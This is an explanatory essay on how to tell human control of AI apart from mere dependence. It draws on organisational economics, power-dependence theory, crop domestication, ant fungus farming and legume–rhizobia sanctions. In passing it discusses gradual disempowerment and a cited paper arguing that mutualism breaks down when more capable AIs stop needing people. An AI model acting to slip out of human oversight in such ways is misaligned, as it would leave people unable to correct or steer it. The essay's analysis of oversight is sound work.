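# Telling human control apart from mutual dependence as societies come to rely on AI

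## Control, dependence and how to tell them apart

As people hand more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), they come to rely on it, and they may or may not still direct it. A city cannot do without its water company, but it can change how the company behaves through a regulator or an election. A small shareholder owns part of a firm but has almost no say in what it does. Economists, sociologists and political scientists developed most of the terms for distinguishing these situations between the 1960s and the 2000s, to describe bosses, carmakers and oil importers rather than machines. The terms matter more now because governments have started to promise that humans will keep control of AI, and nobody can hold them to that promise without a way to check it.

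Two such statements came in November 2026. On the 30th the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four guardrails that Britain wants other countries to accept during its G20 presidency next year. Three cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and away from bad actors. The remaining guardrail, on control, is that AI should do what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

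That is a decent start on a test, since someone could try out both noticing and stepping in. But the Prime Minister's Office named no measure for either. It didn't say how soon someone must notice, who steps in, or how much they can lose by doing so before it stops being a real option. The AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced AI, may fill some of these gaps, as it is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

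When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave AI one sentence in its report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but the sentence gives no test for whether humans are in control. The American account was narrower. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Involvement is easier to check than control, but it is a much weaker requirement. An officer who approves every target a system proposes, with no time or means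 to look into any of them, is involved but not in control.

### The boss who signs everything

An economic model fits this officer rather well. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A principal (the party on whose behalf the work is done) hires an agent to look into several possible projects and recommend one. At first all the projects look alike, and at least one is bad enough that neither party would choose without knowing more. The principal can study the projects herself, and with probability E she learns what each would yield. The agent learns the same with probability e. Both can raise their chances by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort.

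The project she likes best is worth B to her. The one the agent likes best is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how closely their interests coincide. If she has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommended. If only he has learned them, she approves his proposal, since αB is better than nothing and a blind guess would be worse. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her own effort, is therefore

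EB + (1 − E)eαB.

She holds the formal right to decide in every case. She exercises it in a fraction E of them, and the agent gets his way in a fraction (1 − E)e.

Suppose, for illustration, that E is 0.1 and that e and α are both 0.9. Out of a hundred decisions, the boss makes ten and the subordinate makes eighty-one, and in the other nine cases no project starts. The boss gets about 83% of what she would get if she always had her first choice, compared with 10% if she made the same effort without a subordinate. She therefore does very well despite having very little control. The model does not imply that she is lazy or foolish to approve proposals she cannot judge. If she interfered more, the subordinate would also put less effort into investigating, because she would be more likely to overrule him.

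The boss checks until the burden of a little more effort equals its return, (1 − αe)B. That return shrinks as the agent becomes better informed (e) or his interests move closer to hers (α). If αe rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the return falls from half of B to a twentieth of B, so a boss with an excellent subordinate has good reason to stop checking him. This does no great harm in the model, because Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed. But when an AI system's maker updates it every few months, α is what the boss would most want to monitor, and if she has stopped checking, she is badly placed to notice it drop.

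Aghion and Tirole also work out what shifts real authority to subordinates while the boss keeps the formal right to decide. One cause is overload, because the more subordinates a boss has, the harder it is for her to attend to each. They reach the slightly odd result that a well-run firm is always overloaded, since subordinates can trust a boss not to interfere if she is too busy to do so. Another cause is urgency. When a product will soon be obsolete, the boss investigates only briefly before approving it, and if α is high enough she approves it without looking. Good performance measures have a similar effect, because a boss who can pay by results has less need to examine proposals. Somebody who supervises several hundred fast AI agents, and judges them by whether the software passes its tests, meets all three conditions.

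A principal can also lose control when she is well informed. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, she can reverse any decision at no cost once she knows better. In one extension, they suppose instead that stopping a project already under way costs an amount c. She then overrules the agent only when she would gain more than c by doing so, and otherwise lets a choice stand that she knows is wrong. A hospital that knows its records software is poor but cannot afford to replace it is in this position, and better information would not help it.

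Here, *formal control* means the recognised right to decide, stop or replace, and *practical control* means the ability to make a different decision and have it take effect without unbearable loss. Practical control is slightly broader than real authority in Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model, since people can lack it because a change would bring too great a loss, as well as because they know too little. It is also harder to observe than formal control. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, checking afterwards who benefited from decisions, finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek, and counting how often the boss overrules her subordinates. They add that the count needs correcting, because a subordinate who expects a refusal will not propose the project. The count also can't distinguish a boss who agrees with every proposal from one who is unable to judge any of them,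 since neither overrules anyone. Telling them apart requires someone to intervene, for instance by slipping in a bad proposal and seeing whether it is approved.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Where does the cost of saying no come from? The sociologist Richard Emerson had a short answer. In Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), A depends on B to the extent that A cares about goals which B can help or hinder, and less to the extent that A can reach those goals some other way, counting what the other way would cost. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. Emerson then sets the two equal:

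power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

His theory assumes this; he did not establish it by measuring both sides. He offers no single way of measuring either, and thinks each setting needs its own. The premise implies that power belongs to a relation between two parties, so "X has power" is an empty statement until one adds over whom. Power is also only a potential, which becomes visible when A demands something that B does not want to give. Years of smooth service from a supplier are therefore poor evidence about which side has more power, since neither has yet demanded something the other was reluctant to give.

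Two parties who depend on each other equally still have power over each other. Emerson compares two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, who committed a murder together in 1924. Power may be perfectly balanced in both pairs, but Leopold and Loeb each had great power over the other, and Emerson thought one might even describe them as "controlled by the relation itself". This is easy to miss if one asks only which side has more power.

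An unbalanced relation can move back towards balance in four ways. The weaker party can come to want less of what the other provides, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker. Or the weaker party can cut off the stronger one's alternatives, typically by joining with others in the same position, as workers do in a union. Emerson distinguishes these from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that the other's demands hurt less. His examples include the submissive and "painless" loss of freedom among members of low castes. People who have adapted in this way would tend to report satisfaction in a survey, even though the imbalance is as large as before and the next demand may be worse.

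### Sum and difference

Emerson had distinguished two quantities in a relation, the average of the two parties' dependence on each other and the gap between them. Later research on organisations mostly studied the gap. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, separated the two again. They defined *mutual dependence* as the sum of what the parties stand to lose and *power imbalance* as the difference.

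Suppose two parties would each lose 30 per cent of their yearly income if they ended their relationship. In a second pair, one party would lose 55 per cent and the other 5 per cent. In a third pair, both would lose almost nothing.

| Loss to one party | Loss to the other | Mutual dependence (sum) | Power imbalance (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 55 | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

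In the first pair, either party can threaten to leave, and both would regret leaving. In the second, one party would lose only 5 by leaving, while the other will accept almost any loss below 55 to stay. Measuring only how entangled the parties are would miss this difference and group the two pairs together. If we measured only the imbalance, we would group the first pair, Leopold and Loeb, with the third, the casual friends.

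Mutual dependence and power imbalance also have different effects in practice. Casciaro and Piskorski found that among US public companies between 1985 and 2000, mutual dependence drove mergers between firms in different industries, while power imbalance hindered them. Gulati and Sytch (2007) studied how two large American carmakers bought parts from their suppliers. A carmaker did worse where it had more power than the supplier, and the supplier having more power made no difference. Gulati and Sytch had predicted that the carmaker would do better in the first case and worse in the second. Where the two sides depended heavily on each other, the carmaker did better, partly because they worked together more and exchanged better information.

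In a later article, Piskorski and Casciaro argue that unequal partners trade less because they quarrel over fairness, and that this effect grows with their mutual dependence. Past some point, the stronger side takes a larger share of a much smaller gain and ends up worse off than it would be as an equal. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 fit this prediction.

These studies are limited evidence about control. They cover firms, with managers on both sides who can take offence, and they measure mergers and profits rather than who gave the orders. A carmaker could do well from a relationship it had no means of steering. But the studies do count against treating heavy mutual dependence as a symptom of lost control, because two parties can depend heavily on each other and both gain. Measures of dependence show how much the parties would lose if the relationship ended. An observer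 has to find out separately who directs whom while it lasts.

### The first week and the next year

A loss of 55 also has to be stated for a particular time. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made this point about states in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They called the loss a country suffers before it has had time to change its policies *sensitivity*, and the loss that remains after it has changed them *vulnerability*. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil are equally sensitive to a rise in its price. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is much more vulnerable.

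The same goes for a firm whose AI supplier cuts it off. Suppose two firms both lose 55 in the first week. A year later, one has moved to a competitor and is down by 5, while the other is still down by 50. Only the second is dependent in the sense that matters for long-run control, because that kind of dependence is measured by what a party would lose after it had time to find its best alternative. Early losses still matter, because a firm that would go bankrupt before it could switch will give in to many demands to avoid being cut off.

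A *withdrawal test* can measure both figures. It involves removing one party, in fact or in an exercise, and recording how much the other loses and how fast it recovers. The initial loss measures sensitivity, and the loss that remains once things settle measures vulnerability. Such tests are easy to misread. A drill that lasts an afternoon shows only the initial loss, and if everyone knows about it beforehand, they prepare, so it understates even that. If a company switches off one supplier's product while three rivals sell something similar, it learns how much it loses by switching suppliers but very little about how much it would lose without AI.

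The test also has to run in both directions, and it is harder to apply to the supplier's dependence on the user. A large supplier may not notice the loss of a single customer, but it would go out of business if all its customers left together. Its dependence on "the user" is therefore either close to nothing or total, depending on whether users can act together. Acting together is Emerson's fourth way of restoring balance.

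### Dependent on whom?

Emerson's equation applies only to two parties that can want things. A carpenter who cannot work without a particular saw has not given the saw any power, because a saw makes no demands and loses nothing if the carpenter retires. The power belongs to whoever can withhold the saw or raise the price of its blades. "People depend on AI" is therefore about as incomplete as "X has power", because it doesn't identify the *counterparty*, meaning whoever or whatever people depend on in the case at hand.

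If the counterparty is an AI system, it is unclear what "loss" would mean, because philosophers disagree about whether any present system has interests. An observer can instead ask whether copies or successors of the system would keep running if people stopped using it.

More often the counterparty is the company that supplies the system, and the company clearly wants revenue. It can raise prices, change the product or withdraw it, but it has competitors, and courts can give it orders.

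The hardest counterparty to deal with is an economy or institution in which AI does most of the work, because there is nobody in particular to bargain with or dismiss, and a person who wants to leave may have nowhere to go. Arguments about *gradual disempowerment* concern this kind of counterparty. The idea is that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually replaces them, without any sudden takeover.

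The answers can differ sharply between the three. A law firm that can change AI suppliers in an afternoon depends very little on any one of them, but it may be unable to function if it lost all of them. A company may control its own systems very well while the public has hardly any control over the company, in which case humans control AI, but only a few of them do. Burnham addressed this, saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Xi did not specify which humans he meant in the sentence that Xinhua reported.

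### Five questions

An observer can put the same five questions to a field of wheat, a doctor's software or an AI company.

1. Who decides which versions of the other persist? Plant breeders do this when they keep some seed and throw the rest away, and AI companies do it when they retire a model. Call it *selection control*. It reaches further than any single instruction, since it settles what the other party will be like later on. It can also run both ways at once: an employer picks the software, and the software picks among the job applicants.

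2. What would each side lose by leaving? The answer should be two figures, one for each party, after each has had time to adjust. Adding them or subtracting them too early throws away half of what they contain.

3. Can either side detect and punish poor service? Detection is the E in Aghion and Tirole's model. Punishment means a *sanction*, a response that makes poor service costly to the party that gave it, and it usually requires an alternative that one can afford. Plenty of customers have the first without the second.

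4. Which side has changed to suit the other? Biologists speak of *domestication* when a population that lives with another species, and is used by it, evolves as a result, though they dispute the exact definition. People can change much faster than that, in their skills, their laws or (as Emerson noticed) in what they mind. Such changes tend to make leaving more expensive, so an old answer to the second question may no longer hold.

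5. Who is better off than alone? When both species in a relation are, biologists call it a *mutualism*. The boss who signs everything is much better off than she would be by herself, so a yes to this question is no evidence of control. "Alone" is also a slippery standard. Someone who has forgotten how to do a job is better off today with the machine than without it, and may still be worse off than if they had never started using it.

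## Farmers and their crops, from cereals to ant-grown fungus

Crops supply most of the world's food, and some, such as maize, would die out if people stopped sowing them. People and maize therefore depend on each other, yet hardly anyone would say that maize controls people. People have farmed cereals for more than 10,000 years, which is long enough to show how such dependence forms and whether people could still get out of it.

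### How cereals stopped shedding their seed

When a wild cereal ripens, its ears break apart and the grains drop to the ground, where some sprout. A few plants in a wild stand have tougher ears that hold on to their grain. This is normally a handicap, because grain stuck on a dead stalk is less likely to reach the soil.

Farming reverses this. People cut the ripe ears, eat most of the grain and sow the rest the following year. Brittle ears drop some of their grain before the harvest and more during the cutting, while tough ears keep nearly all of theirs. The harvested grain therefore includes a larger share from tough ears than the grain in the field did, and sowing it gives the next crop a larger share of tough-eared plants.

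Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the grain in a field is on tough ears. The harvesters bring home 90% of that grain, but only 50% of the grain on brittle ears. Out of 1,000 grains they collect 9 of the 10 tough-eared ones and 495 of the 990 others, so the tough-eared share of the seed rises to about 1.8%. If every plant breeds true, each harvest multiplies the ratio of tough to brittle by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After n harvests the ratio is

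(1/99) × 1.8ⁿ.

Tough ears become the majority at the eighth harvest and pass 99% at the sixteenth.

The real change was much slower. *Domestication and the evolution of crops* (Alam and Purugganan, 2024) attributes early domestication mostly to weak selection over long periods. If the advantage of tough ears is 1% per harvest instead of 80%, they take about 460 harvests to become the majority and over 900 to pass 99%. The advantage would shrink if people cut the ears before they ripened, picked fallen grain off the ground, or let it regrow in the same plot. Interbreeding with nearby wild plants would slow the change further. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* (2018) sets out the related hypothesis that people in the Fertile Crescent were already cultivating cereals while the plants still looked almost entirely wild.

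In rice, changing one amino acid in the protein made by the gene *Sh4* greatly reduces shedding, although Alam and Purugganan add that many such traits involve a lot of genes. The mechanism is particular to grain crops. Botanists who compared 203 crops of all sorts found that the most common change was in the chemicals that affect flavour, colour and toxicity.

Nobody has to want tough ears, or even notice them. This is close to what Charles Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people keep the plants and animals they value "without a thought for altering the breed". He distinguished it from methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal. According to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026), he thought the unconscious kind might matter more. The harvesters in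 the example are even less deliberate, since they need not prefer some plants to others. Larger grains may have a similar origin. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis suggesting that grains grew larger because seedlings were competing with each other in the field, in which case farmers would not have needed to pick out the big ones.

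This complicates the question of who decides which versions of the other party persist. Early farmers changed their cereals by sorting them every year, but they did not decide which versions would persist. If selection control means *deciding*, they did not have it yet.

Weeds show even more clearly that one party can shape another without controlling it. People who weed a field pull up whatever doesn't look like the crop, so the surviving weeds look more like the crop with each generation. The weeders are selecting very effectively for something they don't want. Some of these mimics later became crops, and rye and oats probably began as weeds, as Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*. To establish control, an observer therefore also has to find out whether the party doing the shaping could aim for a different result and get it. A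 modern wheat breeder can do this, but a Neolithic harvester probably couldn't.

### Who domesticated whom?

If nobody planned the change, it is not obvious why people should get the credit for it. In *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984), David Rindos asked whether the human had domesticated the grass or the grass the human. He wrote that one might "equally well" say that the plants chose humans to protect and spread them. He meant that plants with traits that led people to sow them left more descendants, not that plants make choices. The whole process can be described from the plant's side without changing any of the facts.

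Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* and James Scott's *Against the Grain* brought the question to many more readers. In the popular version, wheat gained more from farming than people did. It was once a wild grass in the Middle East and now covers a good part of the world's farmland, while people do the ploughing, weeding and watering.

Spengler and colleagues accept Rindos's description as accurate, but think it more appropriate to say that both partners evolve in response to each other. Sometimes this goes so far that neither can live without the other, and biologists then call the relation obligate. Cereals have visibly changed, but researchers have struggled to find inherited traits that humans evolved in response. Spengler and colleagues say that critics have challenged or disproved the main examples over the past few years, leaving arguably one clear case. Some farming populations produce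 more amylase, an enzyme in saliva that breaks down starch.

Even the amylase example is shaky. People who make more amylase tend to carry extra copies of the gene for it, but Lord and colleagues cite research that dates the selection for extra copies to hundreds of thousands of years before farming. They mention a better candidate from livestock: some adults can digest milk, which may be a response to keeping cattle and camels. They also caution that selection within the last 20,000 years is extremely hard to detect in a species that lives as long as ours. The lack of evidence therefore only weakly suggests that human bodies did not change, but it is a good reason not to claim that wheat domesticated us in the same sense that we domesticated wheat.

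People also changed in ways that needed no new genes. They settled down, stored grain and had more children than wild plants and game could feed. These changes probably do more than any enzyme to make people depend on cereals.

It is not clear whether the farmers were better off. Lord and colleagues list worse teeth, vitamin and mineral deficiencies, and new diseases among the harms of farming. Measles most likely came from a cattle virus. A population can grow while the average person in it becomes less healthy, so the answer depends on whether "better off" refers to how many descendants the farmers had or how they felt.

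Rindos's redescription works because it counts only descendants. By that measure wheat and people both did very well, but the measure doesn't show who directs the relationship. To find that out, we have to look at a case where one side wants something different. Breeders who want shorter wheat can produce it, and a farmer who dislikes a variety can sow another. Wheat can't switch farmers or withhold a harvest to get better terms.

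### Does domestication require control?

Biologists disagree about whether control belongs in the definition of domestication. Purugganan (2022), in *What is domestication?*, makes control central, defining domestication as a specialised mutualism in which one species controls the fitness of another, meaning its survival and reproduction, to get resources or services from it. The definition doesn't require intent, so ants can be domesticators too. By this definition, humans are not domesticated, because no other species produced human traits by controlling human reproduction.

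Charles Clement, who studies Amazonian crops, objected in a letter the same year that one organism can domesticate another without controlling it, and recommended a return to Rindos. Purugganan replied that he was reserving "domestication" for what evolves out of one kind of mutualism. But in a later essay, *Exploring the Semantic Bog of Definitions of Domestication*, Clement also criticises the recent habit of applying the word to every relation between humans and other species. He argues that universal definitions hide both what people did and how differently societies understand it.

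Lord and colleagues make the most concrete case against treating control as a requirement for domestication. Between 76% and 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, so the dog would be a doubtful example of domestication if control were required. Free-living pigs do an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States, and large populations persist despite intensive culling. Chickens descend from red junglefowl that came to feed around rice fields, and people took more than 500 years to start eating them.

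Another proposed test counts a population as domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside an environment that humans have made, so deaths outnumber births wherever it lives away from people. This can be measured, at least roughly. In one study of a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, camera traps run over about 4,000 nights photographed cats only at farms still in use. By this test, house cats in Europe are domestic, and so are dogs, maize, brown rats, bed bugs and body lice. Horses are not, because herds of them do well without us, and neither are honeybees. Broiler chickens do not fit on the scale, since they no longer breed properly unless someone carefully manages their feed.

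A list that includes bed bugs but not racehorses was bound to draw objections. The evolutionary biologist Eben Gering told the science journalist Bethany Brookshire (2025, *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common*) that biologists already had a term for such populations, "obligate synanthropes", and that he was not sure what a second term added.

Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, raises a more serious objection. Domestication is supposed to be a kind of evolution, but under Lord and colleagues' definition a population can become domestic without evolving. House cats cannot sustain themselves in the European wild, where they have competitors, but they thrive in the Australian bush, where they have none. Birds that nest in tree holes would become domestic if people felled the old trees and put up nest boxes. Spengler and Oliveira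 (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, add the forests of upstate New York, where Spengler, as a boy, often saw cats living deep in the woods. Coyotes have since recovered there and feral cats have become rare, so by the same definition conservation has made the cats more domestic.

Kohl returns to a definition closer to Darwin's. A population is undergoing domestication if it provides people with a resource or service and evolves to provide more of it, whether or not anyone bred it to. Spengler and colleagues instead count as domestication any inherited change in a population that results from interactions with humans. Their definition includes garden weeds, birds at a feeder and, as they say, their own readers.

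| | Purugganan: one species controls another's reproduction for its own gain | Lord and colleagues: cannot persist outside human-made surroundings | Kohl: evolved to serve human use better | Spengler and colleagues: inherited change through contact with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Horse | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bed bug | no | yes | no | yes |
| Leafcutter ants' fungus | yes | no | no | no |
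| Humans | no | no | not discussed | yes |

These differing definitions are messy for a biologist who wants one word with one meaning, but they are quite helpful for telling control from dependence because they measure different things. Purugganan's is about which species controls the other's reproduction, Lord and colleagues' is about what a population would lose if people went away, and Kohl's is about whether the population has changed to suit us. Wheat meets all three, so someone who asks only whether it is "domesticated" may not notice that a population can meet one definition without meeting the others.

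Control and dependence do not always occur together, as horses and bed bugs show. People decide which racehorses breed, although horses as a species could survive without us. Bed bugs cannot live without our buildings, yet people keep trying and failing to get rid of them. Their dependence does not give us complete power over them, because we would have to stop living in houses to use it, and because a bed bug cannot change its behaviour in response to a threat. Dependence gives the other party control only if that party can withdraw what it provides without too much harm to itself.

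Kohl's objection is a fair complaint about a definition of an evolutionary process, but what Lord and colleagues say about cats describes dependence accurately. How much a partner loses by leaving depends on conditions outside the relationship, which can change even if both partners stay the same.

### Giving up cereals

The definition Lord and colleagues propose covers only the crop's need for people. Measuring people's need for the crop would require a case where a farming society stopped growing cereals, which may have happened in Britain.

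Cereals reached the British Isles in about 4000 BC, but Stevens and Fuller (2012) argue in *Did Neolithic farming fail?* that cereal farming did not last. On their account, people in Britain lived largely by herding between 3300 and 1500 BC and returned to growing crops on a large scale only in the Middle Bronze Age. The population fell as cereals declined, and Stevens and Fuller think a change in climate set this off.

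Direct dating showed that some charred grains archaeologists had assigned to this period had worked their way in from another. Stevens and Fuller therefore used more than 700 radiocarbon dates taken directly from crops and edible wild plants. Each date is a spread of likely years. They added up the spreads to get a curve for cereals and see when it fell.

The curve could also have fallen because there were fewer people to char grain, or because they cooked in ways that charred less of it. Bishop (2015), in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, examined the Scottish plant remains in detail to test whether the account holds for the whole of the British Isles, and proposed several other explanations for the pattern.

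Pottery gives another reason for doubt. *Neolithic culinary traditions revealed by cereal, milk and meat lipids in pottery* (2022) reports chemical traces of wheat in cooking pots from about 3600 to 3300 BC, found at Scottish crannogs (small artificial islands). Charred wheat is almost absent from that region, yet people there were apparently eating wheat, perhaps as a milky gruel. The pots are older than the supposed gap, so they cannot show that farming continued through it, but they do show that a lack of preserved grain is weak evidence that farming had stopped.

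If Stevens and Fuller are right even about part of Britain, farmers there were still able to give up cereals some 700 years after they started growing them. They continued to farm, since they kept their cattle and sheep. It is hard to say how much the change harmed them. Giving up cereals could have caused the fall in population, or a worse climate could have caused both. And if the harvests were failing anyway, it is odd to describe the change as people exercising control over their food supply. Being able to survive without something is useful to a party that wants to bargain or choose, but when people are forced to give something up, their survival shows only that they could live without it.

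A few scattered herding communities can live without grain, but eight billion people can't. This dependence could develop simply because more people ate wheat, without growers losing any control over the crop.

### Ants that farm

Long before humans farmed, some ants began cultivating fungus, about 66 million years ago according to *The fungus Escovopsis* (Elliot, Montoya and colleagues, 2025). Most of the farming species feed their fungus on insect droppings and bits of dead plants, and in these simpler systems the fungus can also live outside the nest. In the more specialised systems, the fungus lives only with the ants and grows nutritious swellings, which the workers pick off and feed to the larvae. Leafcutter ants, which bring their fungus fresh leaves, belong to this group. They depend on the fungus for food, and nobody has yet found it growing without them.

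The surrounding climate may have first made the fungus depend on the ants. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* (Brooker, Casey and colleagues, 2020) cites a reconstruction of the ants' family tree in which the looser kind of farming began in rainforest and the obligate kind evolved later, in dry places where the fungus could not live outside the ants' damp nests. This resembles the case of the European cats, except that here evolution then made the dependence permanent.

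Leafcutters are strict about what they grow. A nest of the genus *Atta* can have more than two million workers and up to 5,000 separate gardens, and lasts 10 to 20 years. Mueller, Scott and colleagues (2010), in *Monoculture of Leafcutter Ant Gardens*, used DNA fingerprinting to test whether all the gardens in a nest contain the same strain of fungus. They dug up six nests in Panama and tested an average of 73 samples from each. Apart from five apparent mutants, every nest had one strain throughout. In four of the nests, samples taken five years apart contained the same strain. Their results from Texas agree, but are weaker evidence because they sampled only a few gardens per nest there.

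This uniformity starts with the queen, who carries a small pellet of her home nest's fungus in her mouth when she leaves to found a colony. All her gardens grow from that pellet, which Mueller and colleagues estimate contains several thousand fungal cells or more. They tested 44 to 50 departing queens from each of three Texan nests and found that all the queens from a given nest carried the same strain, apart from two possible mutations.

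Growing a single strain is good for the ants because strains that share a nest would compete, and the one best at crowding out the others would not necessarily feed the ants best. But as with bananas and potatoes, it makes the gardens more vulnerable to disease, since an infection that can kill one garden can kill them all. Small workers constantly patrol and clean the gardens. The ants wall off infected gardens, and as a last resort the colony moves to a new nest with its healthy gardens and abandons the sick ones.

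Weeding out bad fungus gives the ants some control, and is a crude version of the sanctions that some plants impose on their partners. The ants are less good at choosing between strains. When Mueller's group offered workers closely related strains in the laboratory, the workers showed no strong or consistent preference. Mueller and colleagues think the partnership is probably maintained largely by partner fidelity feedback. The ants and their fungus stay together for many years and pass to the next generation together, so a strain that feeds its colony badly weakens the colony that would spread it, and inferior strains die out even if the ants don't select against them.

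The fungus also affects what the ants can grow. In *Acromyrmex*, another group of leafcutters, the fungus appears to produce compounds that suppress incompatible strains. The ants spread these compounds around the garden as they work, which keeps foreign strains from establishing themselves. The existing strain therefore restricts which strains could replace it, much as office software can lock out competitors by using its own file format. However, the leafcutter *Atta texana* can grow several quite different strains together in laboratory gardens, so in that species the compounds are either missing or less important.

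Obligate partnerships are hard to study because removing one partner kills the other. In looser partnerships, researchers can remove one partner and see how the other fares. Brooker and colleagues did this on a reef in Belize, where the longfin damselfish tends a patch of algae and chases other fish away. Swarms of tiny shrimps shelter in some of these patches, and their waste fertilises the algae. When the researchers removed the damselfish, predators attacked the shrimps significantly more often, whereas attacks did not rise significantly when the fish stayed.

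They had to rely on a comparison to judge the effect on the fish. Damselfish with shrimps spent more time chasing intruders and less time feeding, yet had larger energy reserves than damselfish without them. Only about 31% of the damselfish they surveyed had a swarm, so the fish can evidently live without one, but every swarm they found was living with a damselfish of one species or another. Both partners gain, but the shrimps seem to need the relationship more.

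### Changing the strain, keeping the crop

A leafcutter colony would die without its fungus, but over millions of years leafcutter lineages have changed which fungus they grow. Leafcutters as a group are about 8 million years old, while the group of fungi they now grow is less than 3 million years old. Mueller and colleagues infer that new fungal lineages have spread from one ant species to another.

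Human farmers do this much faster. A grower who dislikes one variety of wheat can sow another next season, as long as somebody has kept the seed, but the world could not give up cereals for even a year. Similarly, the law firm could lose one AI supplier with little harm, but losing all of them would be a catastrophe. Farmers can therefore have firm control over which variety they grow while being extremely dependent on cereals as a whole.

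The ants had much less control over replacing their fungus than a wheat grower has over changing seed. A wheat grower can read the yield figures in August and order different seed in September, but no ant colony chose a better fungus and went to get it. Bad strains disappeared largely because the colonies that grew them did poorly, which doesn't help a colony whose fungus is failing now.

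## Plants that reward and punish their partners

Leafcutter ants pass their fungus from one generation to the next, but each bean or pea seedling gets the bacteria that supply it with nitrogen from the soil around it. It takes on whatever strains live there, and some of those take the plant's food and supply little or nothing in return. Such strains are common in some soils, yet they have not driven out the useful ones. Biologists disagree about whether the useful strains persist because plants punish the others.

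### What a bacterium gains by doing less

Nitrogen makes up almost four-fifths of the air, but plants cannot use it in that form. Bacteria called rhizobia can fix nitrogen, which means turning it into ammonia. They enter the roots of legumes, such as beans, peas and clover, and the root grows a small swelling called a nodule around them. The plant feeds the bacteria carbon compounds and receives ammonia. A single bacterium that enters the root can have many millions of descendants within a few weeks.

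Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy that the bacteria could spend on their own growth. Several strains usually share a plant. Suppose ten strains each occupy a tenth of the nodules, and one of them stops fixing. The plant gets 10% less nitrogen, and all ten strains suffer equally from the plant's poorer growth, but the strain that stopped keeps all the energy it saved. If the plant treats all its nodules alike, natural selection will favour strains that fix very little.

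*Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* reports that peas could distinguish a nitrogen-fixing strain from an otherwise identical non-fixing mutant only after nodules had formed. The plant can therefore respond to a non-fixing strain only after the bacteria have entered.

### Replacing the air with argon

In 2003 Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested whether soybeans respond to bacteria that stop fixing nitrogen. They used a normal strain and changed the air, because a mutant strain that couldn't fix nitrogen might have differed in other ways too. They replaced the nitrogen in the air with argon and kept the usual share of oxygen, so the bacteria kept their ability to fix nitrogen but had almost none to fix. They estimated that fixation fell to about 1% of normal.

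The researchers compared air with the argon mixture at three scales. In one experiment, they kept whole root systems in one gas or the other for about three months. In another, they divided the roots of each of twelve plants between two sealed compartments, one with air and one with the argon mixture, for five weeks. In the last, they fitted small chambers around two nodules of equal size on the same plant and gave each a different gas for ten days. The last two experiments are the most informative because each plant had working and idle nodules at the same time and could treat them differently.

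The idle bacteria multiplied more slowly at all three scales, and their reproductive success fell by about half. If the plants had done nothing, these bacteria should have multiplied faster, because they were saving energy. When Kiers's team stored bacteria from the divided roots in sand for five months, those that had been fixing nitrogen also survived better.

The plants seem to have done this by restricting oxygen. A legume controls how easily gas passes into a nodule, and within 48 hours the idle nodules were letting in less oxygen and contained less of it. If the plant had cut off the bacteria's food instead, they would have used less oxygen, and the level inside would have risen. Kiers's team also considered whether the idle bacteria had run short of nitrogen themselves, but calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have been enough for the bacteria to quadruple in ten days.

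The plant can do this only because the bacteria need something that it can withhold. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which applies this biology to AI, calls that ability "leverage". The plant's leverage is about as strong as it can be, because a bacterium sealed in a nodule has no other source of oxygen. The paper observes that mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other. It also cites the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argue that people and AIs could both benefit from trade if AIs had rights to hold property and make contracts. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from this argument, because those might not need anything from people.

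### Punishment or good housekeeping?

The economist Glen Weyl, the biologist Megan Frederickson and colleagues raised the main objection in *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (2010). They treated the plant as an employer and the bacteria as its workers, and asked whether the plant's response was really punishment. Frederickson told the Harvard Gazette (*I'll get mine, Jack*, 2010) that plants seem to respond to a cheating partner as they would to any other setback, "such as infertile soil". Plants routinely stop supplying resources to shoots, flowers and roots that don't yield enough in return, and they may be doing the same to an idle nodule.

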